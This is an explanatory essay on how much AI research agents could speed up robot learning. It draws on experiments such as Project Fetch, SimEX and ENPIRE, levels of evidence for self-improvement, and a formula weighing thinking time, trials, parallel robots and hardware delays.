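Anthropic's Project Fetch tested a different part of robotics work, getting an unfamiliar machine to run. In the first phase, in August 2025, two randomly assigned teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program an off-the-shelf robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time. That team got more done and worked faster. Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

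In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the robot dog programming tasks from an experiment ten months earlier, using Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and laser distance sensor, writing a program to steer the dog, and detecting the ball.

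| | Four tasks that both human teams finished | Lines of code written for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Averaged over three trials, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the quicker human team. Much of its code worked the first time, but it chose an outdated program for detecting the ball and had to work around the result.

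The model failed at the last step, which was to make the robot dog fetch the ball without a person steering. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The volunteers had also failed to program this, though with some practice they could nudge the ball back by steering the dog themselves. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, with more time and better supporting software.

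The 19-fold figure compares the model with beginners. A roboticist who had connected to a robot dog like this before might have needed minutes for jobs that took the volunteers hours. Anthropic also designed and ran the test of its own model. None of the tasks required low-level control, so the test did not show whether the model could have managed it.

Connecting sensors and making software packages work together is part of robotics, and it can take weeks of a project. In ten months, Anthropic's models went from being unable to connect to the robot to finishing in minutes. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics during that time, so progress on general coding did carry over to this part of the work. It stopped carrying over in the ball task, when the program had to react to a moving object, notice an error and correct it in time.

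### Newer results

Several groups have since tried to reduce the time agents need on real robots. Amazon's *SimEX* (2026) lets a coding agent experiment in a simulator before it uses the real robot. Agents learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates with no human demonstrations and ten minutes of practice on the real robot, which is enough for 20 attempts if each takes 30 seconds.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the agent can use it to work out a procedure, such as which corner of the towel to lift first, and then adjust the details on the robot. *SimEX* calls such a simulator a "roughly correct laboratory". If the approach works for other tasks, inaccuracy, one of the main worries about simulation, would matter less. However, handling a towel takes less precision than inserting a tight-fitting pin.

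A Berkeley team used GPT-6 Astra to build the simulator as well. 张 (2026) reports in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* that the researchers gave the model a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built and refined a simulation that reproduced the movement, including how the sponge deforms. Agents then assembled a control program from separate skills, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, and improved it in the simulation until it worked on the real robot.

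One test failed because the robot misjudged the weight of the rod and knocked it over. The researchers, rather than the AI, decided that the video of the failure was worth using. After they sent it, the AI revised the simulation and then the program, much as a human engineer would. The video gave the AI more information about the failure than a score of zero would have.

Ambi Robotics already uses the same method commercially. It used agents to analyse its sorting data and update how its robots behave. Tests suggest the update lets each robot sort more than 15,000 extra packages a year, and it runs on about 30% of the company's American robots. A robot that sorted around 500 packages an hour for 4,000 hours a year would sort about 2 million, so the improvement would be under 1%. Only a company with a large fleet could measure a change that small or benefit much from it.

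*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) tested a coding agent called HexaAnything on a two-armed robot. It succeeded in all three trials on five of seven tabletop tasks. Three successes in three trials are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeded only 37% of the time would still get three out of three in about one of every 20 sets of trials.

The highest recent figures come from PyRUA-REAL, a system in which coding agents explore with a real robot, refine their programs and store the ones that work as reusable skills. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), an AI-written summary of the research, gives average success rates of 91.1% on eight real tasks and 84.4% on 42 tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated test of handling objects. On the RoboDojo leaderboard of 28 September, six weeks earlier, the best system succeeded 31.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 22.5%. The two RoboDojo results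 may cover different tasks or allow different amounts of practice, so the apparent large improvement needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Agents have also started to design robot bodies. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents, among them Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, designed every robot, while people built the robots and judged videos of them in action. The agents could propose changes to the simulator in response to the real tests, and an automatic check determined which changes were accepted. ARIA expects the same division in its work on robot hands, with design automated and people doing the building.

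### Has any system improved how it improves?

The most ambitious hope for research AI is that it will improve robots and also get better at improving them, so that progress speeds up. Several recent systems are described as "self-improving" or "self-evolving". The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what each kind of claim would require.

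They separate what a robot can do, *x*, from the procedure that improves it, φ. The first covers its policy and stored skills. The second covers the choice of practice tasks, the reward and the training code. With new experience *D*, each can change:

- next *x* = *U*_φ(*x*, *D*), meaning that the procedure uses experience to update the robot's abilities
- next φ = *R*(φ, *x*, *D*), meaning that the system uses experience to revise the procedure itself

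In ordinary robot learning only the first line operates, and φ stays as the engineers wrote it. The survey defines four levels of evidence.

| Level | What the evidence shows | How it might look with the steel pin |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during one attempt, then loses the change | It misses the hole, shifts its hand and succeeds, but starts from scratch next time |
| L1 | The robot keeps an ability for later attempts | Training on past misses makes the policy better from then on |
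| L2 | The system revises its own improvement procedure and goes on using the revision | It rewrites the training code, and the new code trains the next policy |
| L3 | The revised procedure produces more improvement than the old one, under equal conditions | From the same starting policy and with the same robot time, the new code trains a better policy |

Many systems have reached L1. In one example from the survey, 16 robots practised eight tasks for four hours (about 60 robot-hours), and their success rate at restocking a freezer rose from 92% to 97%. People had designed the training procedure, and it did not change as the robots improved.

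Eureka and ENPIRE go further, and both fit the description of L2. Eureka writes a new reward and uses it to train the next policy, so part of φ changes. In ENPIRE, the agents rewrite the training code and share successful changes with each other. But much of the procedure stays fixed in both. Eureka's method of generating rewards never changes. ENPIRE's scoring and resetting programs can't change once the second stage begins, and its language model doesn't change during the experiment.

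Han and colleagues don't assign every system a level, but they credit no robot system with L3. To show L3, an experimenter would make copies of one starting policy, give some to the old procedure and some to the revised one, allow both the same resources and test the results on tasks that neither had used for practice. The quantity to measure is

Δ*G* = average of [gain with the revised procedure − gain with the old procedure]

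Suppose the starting policy inserts the pin 40% of the time. After ten hours of robot time, the old procedure raises this to 60% and the revised one to 75%. The gains are 20 and 35 points, so Δ*G* is 15 points. A positive Δ*G* isn't enough by itself, because it could also mean that both procedures made the policy worse and the revised one did less damage. The system must also have produced the revision itself, since a revision written by an engineer wouldn't show that the system can improve the procedure.

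Most published results don show whether a rising success rate came from a better procedure or from more practice with the old one. PhysicalRSI 1.0, the RoboDojo leader, takes the "RSI" in its name from recursive self-improvement. It revises the software around a fixed model and keeps changes to it. Its score shows that the resulting system is good at the tasks, but not that the revisions made it any faster at learning new ones.

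One of ENPIRE's experiments comes fairly close to L3. After the agents had mastered pin insertion, they summarized what they had learned about training. New agents received this summary before they began learning to insert the graphics processor, and they reached a high success rate. The summary changed how the new agents learned, and it carried over to a different task. The experiment would count as L3 only if the same agents did worse without the summary in repeated runs with equal robot time.

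A result from Sakana AI resembles an L3 test in another way. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system of coding agents that came up with its own search method for training controllers. The method matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard human-made method, on five of seven simulated control tasks that were new to it. This suggests AI can find a decent general learning method, at least for simulated robots. But the test compared an AI's method with a human one, and for a loop that speeds up, a system has to beat its own previous method and then do so again.

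Han and colleagues cite a simulated robotics project that did not reach its intended result despite many rounds of self-improvement and repairs by people. Another study found that having a robot collect its own data isn't always a better use of resources than gathering more human demonstrations. These individual attempts don't show that a self-improving loop is impossible.

Choosing what to practise seems to matter a great deal. The RoboCoach system used a world model to guide which skills a robot practised next. Over three rounds with 150 additional human demonstrations, average success on three tasks rose from 13% to 75%, compared with 30% for a version that spread its data collection evenly. If a research AI discovered better rules for choosing what to practise on its own and kept them, the gains could build on each other.

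Researchers have begun to design tests that could detect what an agent has retained. *SEAR* (2026) compares seven leading language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In one mode, the model does its own research. The controls separate what an agent has retained from the effects of extra tries, a bigger budget, familiar tasks or luck. The agents can't inspect or alter the judge that grades all the results.

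For short tasks, an L3 test on real robots wouldn't take very long. A single agent needed a little over 90 minutes to master pin insertion, so ten runs with the old procedure and ten with a revised one would take just over 30 hours of robot time, or about five hours if eight stations did separate runs at the same time. Twenty runs would be enough to detect a large advantage, such as learning twice as fast, but detecting a small one would take many more.

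## When more intelligence would be enough

An AI that got better at improving robots would still have to wait for each robot to finish its trials. Trials can take a few hours for one task and months for another, so a more intelligent AI would help much more with some tasks than with others.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He adapts the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei asks what would be in short supply, like the planes, once intelligence was plentiful. He lists five things:

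- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments take time, and many have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people**, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits.
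- **Physical laws**, which no amount of intelligence can break.

The first two are the main worries in robotics. Complexity matters less than it might seem, because a robot can look at a dropped shirt after it lands and doesn't have to predict exactly how it will fall. Physical laws matter mostly for hardware, where gears trade speed for force however good the software is.

Amodei thinks that AI could make biology progress about ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of work into five to ten. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and hardware design involve an "unavoidable constant delay". Experiments in robot control can be much shorter than those in biology. An attempt at inserting a steel pin takes half a minute, whereas growing cells can take days or weeks. Developing new robot hardware is more like biology, since a wear test also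 has to run to completion.

He also suggests two signs that a field is short of intelligence, both of which he sees in biology: the same few people often make several major discoveries, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Robot learning fits this pattern less well. For imitation learning, Xiao and colleagues cite a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle, so the idea was available for decades before roboticists had the data and computing power for today's results. This suggests they lacked more than ingenuity.

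### A formula for one project

A simple formula makes it easier to see which delays matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to learn a new task. The project takes

*T* = *C*/*s* + *nt*/(*km*) + *H*

where

- *C* is the time people would spend thinking and programming, and *s* is how many times faster AI does it
- *n* is the number of trials people would run on the robot, and *t* is the length of each trial
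- *k* is the factor by which better-chosen experiments reduce the number of trials
- *m* is the effective number of robots working in parallel
- *H* is the delay for building and testing new hardware.

The formula assumes that these steps follow one another. A laboratory that ordered parts while it was still programming would finish sooner.

Let *C* be 12 months, *nt* 10 months and *H* 2 months. People with one robot then need 24 months.

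| What changes | Months of thinking + trials + hardware | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 + 10 + 2 | 24 | – |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.12 + 10 + 2 | 12.12 | 2 times |
| The AI also needs a fifth of the trials (*k* = 5) | 0.12 + 2 + 2 | 4.12 | 6 times |
| The laboratory also has four effective robots (*m* = 4) | 0.12 + 0.5 + 2 | 2.62 | 9 times |
| As above, but with no new hardware | 0.12 + 0.5 + 0 | 0.62 | 35 times (from 22 months) |
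| As above, but new hardware takes a year | 0.12 + 0.5 + 12 | 12.62 | 2.7 times (from 34 months) |

Making the thinking a hundred times faster only halves the length of the project, because the trials and the hardware still take a year. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would save about three more days.

Besides speeding up thinking, AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and focus the second on the key questions, as Amodei points out in a footnote. *k* measures this effect. In the example, it raises the speed-up from twofold to nearly sixfold without extra robots. Slow trials therefore would not limit research AI to doubling the pace.

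The improvements also reinforce one another. If people had four effective robots and chose their experiments five times better, but still thought at human speed, the project would take 14.5 months, 1.7 times faster than before. Thinking a hundred times faster would then speed it up by another five and a half times, so research AI would help much more in a laboratory that can test its ideas quickly.

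The value of *k* is very uncertain. Coding agents that experimented in a rough simulator needed only ten minutes of practice on a real robot to learn to fold towels, which suggests that *k* can be large. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents whose papers graders rejected had reasonable ideas and abandoned them after weak tests. An AI that did that with robots could need more trials than a person would, which would make *k* less than one. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) supports this worry, because it lists choosing what to pursue as a remaining bottleneck even though it assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better than people.

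Choosing trials well matters most when trials are slow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that if tests were cheap and fast, researchers could try many options until something worked, and extra intelligence would add little. In the example, cutting the number of trials to a fifth saves eight months with one robot but only six days with 40 effective robots.

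### Why eight robots may not count as eight

The effective number of robots, *m*, can be much lower than the actual number. Xiao and colleagues' eight robots were often idle while the agents were reasoning, and finished only about two and a half times as fast as one robot, so *m* was about 2.5.

Even if the AI could think instantly, some trials would have to wait for the results of others. Suppose the ten months of trials are 300 one-day trials in ten rounds of 30, and the results of each round determine what to try in the next. Thirty robots could finish in ten days, but 300 robots couldn't finish any faster. To finish sooner, the AI would have to manage with fewer rounds.

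Testing a finished policy is different, because nobody has to think between attempts. Eight robots could make the 30,000 attempts of a strict reliability test in an eighth of the time one robot would take, so here they count as eight. However, *k* stays at one, because the purpose of the test is to count failures.

### How far the slow steps hold back the rest

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the same problem more generally. He treats research as a large set of tasks and, in his main example, combines them with a harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest values count most. Computer scientists use the same average in Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a program that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

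In his example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive while people kept the rest of the work, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. Removing a third of the work makes research 1.5 times faster, and the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and microscopes and other equipment do the rest, the limit falls to 1.44.

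A robotics laboratory could similarly spend less on programmers and buy more robots, which would raise *m*. But money can't shorten a test that requires a sensor to survive a month of rubbing.

The limit rises quickly as AI also takes over people's tasks. With infinitely capable AI, progress could be up to four times faster if a quarter of the human tasks were automated, and up to 225 times faster if 90% were. Jones finds that AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. On this model, an AI that also put the cup back after every attempt and replaced worn grippers could speed up robotics more than a more intelligent one that left those jobs to people.

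Jones takes the strength of the bottlenecks from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at differences between the people on research teams, so applying its results to AI is an extrapolation. As an everyday check, he notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has advanced far less than that. Simulators have brought a comparable speedup to robotics, giving a policy months of practice in an hour. They have helped a great deal with walking but much less with delicate handling, so the strength of the bottleneck seems to vary even within robotics.

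An explanation can also easily reach the right overall figure for the wrong reason. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology by supposing that 90% of research is routine work that AI can speed up and 10% is insights that must come one after another. That gives a limit of ten, but the 10% appears to be an assumption that fits Amodei's figure, not a measurement. The paper also treats thinking as the slow part, whereas Amodei attributes much of the delay to experiments and hardware.

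For robots, measuring the time spent on each step would be more useful. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) takes a similar approach to medicine, considering mental and physical tasks separately. It reports some tenfold improvements, but cautions that we can't judge how much time AI saves in drug discovery without counting the work of validating its proposals.

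### Five conditions

The formula gives a large speed-up when a project needs no new hardware and its trials are few, short or easy to run side by side. More intelligence would therefore be enough to master a task quickly if five things were true:

1. A person can already do the task by operating the robot remotely.
2. A program can tell whether the robot has succeeded and can put everything back for the next attempt.
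3. A simulator ranks designs in roughly the right order, or the robot needs few real trials.
4. The result doesn't have to pass a long wear test.
5. If robot learning still lacks an important idea, researchers can test that idea with the robots, data and computers they already have.

The first condition shows that the robot's body is good enough, so *H* can be close to zero.

The second condition shortens each trial and lets one laboratory run many robots. Without it, research can continue, but only while someone is there to stand beside the robots.

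For the third condition, how well the simulator ranks the designs matters more than how accurate it is. Suppose an AI has 100 designs, of which one works. Finding it by testing designs on the robot in random order would take about 50 tests on average. If the simulator always ranks the good design in its top ten, the average falls to between five and six, so *k* is about nine. A simulator that gets every force wrong by 20% might still manage this. But if it systematically ranks designs higher when they exploit its errors, the good one could end up last, and testing in random order would be better.

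Scores based on recordings can mislead in the same way, as they did with two of Sunday's laundry models. Research AI could make such scores more reliable, but it would need real trials to find out whether it had succeeded.

The last two conditions are about delays that faster thinking can't remove. Each new version of a part takes at least as long as its wear test. A new idea could take much longer to test if it works only with data that nobody has collected, as with Dyna's lockbox key.

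### Walking

Walking comes closest to meeting all five conditions, although the first needs some adjustment. People can't keep these robots balanced by remote control, but existing controllers already make them walk, run and perform gymnastics. This shows as clearly as remote control would that the hardware is adequate.

Most of the trials can take place in simulation, where a program measures the robot's speed, detects when it falls and restarts it. Practising at once, 4,000 simulated robots can complete a combined ten months of practice in less than two hours. Nearly all the remaining time goes to thinking and programming, the work that research AI speeds up most. In an early example of an agent doing this work, Claude ran 70 experiments with a simulated four-legged robot.

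The simulator still has to include whatever the robot will meet outside, such as kerbs and small children. Research AI could add thousands of scenes with these in them, and engineers would learn from real falls which ones it had left out. Those falls are expensive and dangerous, since a full-size humanoid may damage itself or injure somebody nearby. For ordinary ground, though, more intelligence may well be enough.

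### Inserting a pin

Pin insertion also meets most of the conditions. People can do it by operating a robot, and ENPIRE showed that agents can write the programs that score each attempt and set up the next. The arms didn't need special touch sensors. According to Xiao and colleagues, the turning force in the gripper's motor substituted for touch and was crucial for noticing slips and controlling the grip in precise work.

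If *k* is 5 and *m* is 2.5, practice that would take people with one robot 83 hours (10,000 attempts) would take under seven hours, so the AI could try a new approach every night.

Only the third condition is in doubt. In ENPIRE's block-sliding task, two of the three agents failed on real robots after simulated results that showed no sign of a problem, and a tight steel pin is harder to simulate than a sliding block. Research AI would probably have to rely on real trials, though these are short. A pin with only 0.05 mm of clearance may also need a softer wrist or a better sensor, in which case *H* would no longer be zero.

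### Folding laundry

People have folded clothes by teleoperating robots, and Sunday's robot now does it alone in unfamiliar homes, so the hardware is good enough for this task too. A single shirt is easy to reset, because the robot can pick it up and drop it in a heap. Judging the result is harder, since neatness is partly a matter of taste. An AI model could grade photographs if people first checked that its grades agreed with theirs.

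These trials are much slower than those with pins. Telling 99% success from 99.5% takes 4,700 trials of each policy, which would take nearly 350 hours in all at the typical speed of Sunday's robot. Ten robots could do that in a day and a half. The delay is tolerable for one comparison, but an AI with a hundred small improvements to test would have to choose carefully which ones to try.

A more intelligent AI would therefore help laundry robots mainly through *k*, for example by working out the procedure in a rough simulator first. A laboratory also needs to test on many kinds of garments and homes, because folding the same T-shirt 4,700 times shows very little about how well a robot can fold a blouse.

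### A touch-sensitive skin

More intelligence alone would not be enough to develop a new robot skin. People have to make each sample before a person or machine can test it or operate a robot through it.

AI could help choose where to put the sensors by weighing wiring complexity against cost and flexibility. But Inference Magazine argues that a computer simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how the material holds up under a month of intense use.

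Suppose each version takes two weeks to make and a month to test. If engineers needed eight rounds, the work would take a year. An AI that chose its designs well enough to finish in three rounds would still need four and a half months, however quickly it produced them. Making a hundred versions at once might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still last six weeks.

The AI might also find a shorter test. For example, small changes in a sensor's readings over the first three days might predict whether it will fail within a month. Amodei hopes for something similar in medicine, where reliable signs of ageing would let researchers test treatments without waiting decades. The three rounds would take less than three months if each used a three-day test and a full month-long test followed at the end. The laboratory would first need to run some full-length tests to learn which early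 changes predict failure.

Once the skin is finished, the robot needs a policy that can use it. Older recordings contain no readings from the new sensors, so the robot has to collect them. That adds trials after the hardware delay, although research AI could prepare the training code and a simulated version of the skin in the meantime.

### Which delay each side has in mind

The arguments about research AI and robots differ largely in which part of the formula they treat as the main obstacle.

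| Position | Main obstacle | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers would soon solve robot control (Aschenbrenner) | Thinking, *C*/*s* | Simulation and better learning keep the real trials short |
| A capable AI could operate existing robots itself | None that lasts long | It learns a new robot in hours, and existing bodies are good enough |
| Trials on real robots set the pace (Goldberg, Inference Magazine) | Trials and data, *nt*/(*km*) | Better-chosen experiments and larger fleets help only gradually |
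| Robots lack touch and strong, springy muscles (Brooks, Read) | Hardware, *H* | Software can't make up for the missing parts |
| Robot learning needs a new idea (LeCun) | The hardest part of *C* | AI built from language models can't find the idea much sooner than people |

Some of these views are compatible because they concern different tasks. Brooks is thinking of a hand that finds an object in a bag by touch, while the argument for AI researchers is strongest for walking. A single value of *H* for "robotics" would hide that difference.

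LeCun's position is unusual because it concerns thinking, which AI is supposed to speed up. To represent it, we can split the 12 months of thinking into nine months of ordinary work and three months spent on an idea that only people can find. With the other improvements in place, the project then takes about 5.6 months, and the speed-up falls from ninefold to a little over fourfold. If people took ten years to find the idea instead of three months, research AI would make almost no difference until somebody found it.

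Genewein and colleagues describe a related "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI might propose new concepts at digital speed, but it would have to test them in the physical world, where chemical reactions take a fixed time and heavy objects can move only so fast. They are also optimistic that more capable AI may form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. They don't estimate which effect would be larger, because forecasts about general robotics are outside their scope.

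### Would a very capable AI change every term?

The examples so far keep the hardware delay fixed while AI improves the rest. A very capable AI could shorten that delay too, by designing parts that work the first time, running machine shops overnight and building more robots. Amodei similarly thinks that other factors would limit what AI can do at first, but that AI would increasingly find ways around them.

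In an interview in early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether robotics would be solved quickly once AI amounted to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei replied that AI would become much better than people at designing robots and would also get better at controlling them. It might learn to control them from video games or simulated robots, without needing to learn as a person does. He expected robotics to take perhaps "another year or two", including some time for the technology to spread. Amodei, whose company sells AI models, gave no calculation for this estimate.

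In the formula, the speedup depends heavily on the hardware delay, *H*. Suppose AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, needs a fiftieth of the trials and has 40 effective robots. If *H* stays at two months, the project is only 12 times faster than before. If the AI also cuts *H* to two weeks, the project is about 46 times faster. So the objection is right that assuming a fixed *H* can greatly understate how useful AI would be.

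But these preparations take time too. Somebody has to build the 40 robots, and a simulator needs measurements of real contact before anyone can trust its rankings. A laboratory can reuse this work in later projects, so the first project would go much more slowly than the tenth. One reader of Inference Magazine's essay describes the same pattern for the whole economy, with people still having to do much of the physical work at first and the loop between research, robots, energy and factories gradually speeding up until it could run without people.

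An AI also needs some minimum number of trials. If 1,000 explanations for a failure are equally plausible, a test that reports only success or failure can at best rule out half of them, so the AI needs about ten tests (2 to the power 10 is 1,024). It needs fewer if it records forces and video, or knows enough physics to rule out most explanations in advance. Ten tests is very few for a pin, but for a skin that takes six weeks per round, ten tests run one after another would take more than a year.

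The objection can become true by definition, as can the argument that a true intelligence explosion would produce an AI able to operate any robot. If "very capable" means capable enough to shorten every delay, then a very capable AI would make robotics progress quickly. Turning the objection into a forecast requires estimating how many prototypes the AI would need and how long each would take to build and test. Amodei's extra year or two and Aschenbrenner's few years both leave time for this work. A forecast of a few weeks would require *H* to be almost zero, which is plausible for new software on an existing arm but not for a hand whose skin has to survive a month of use.
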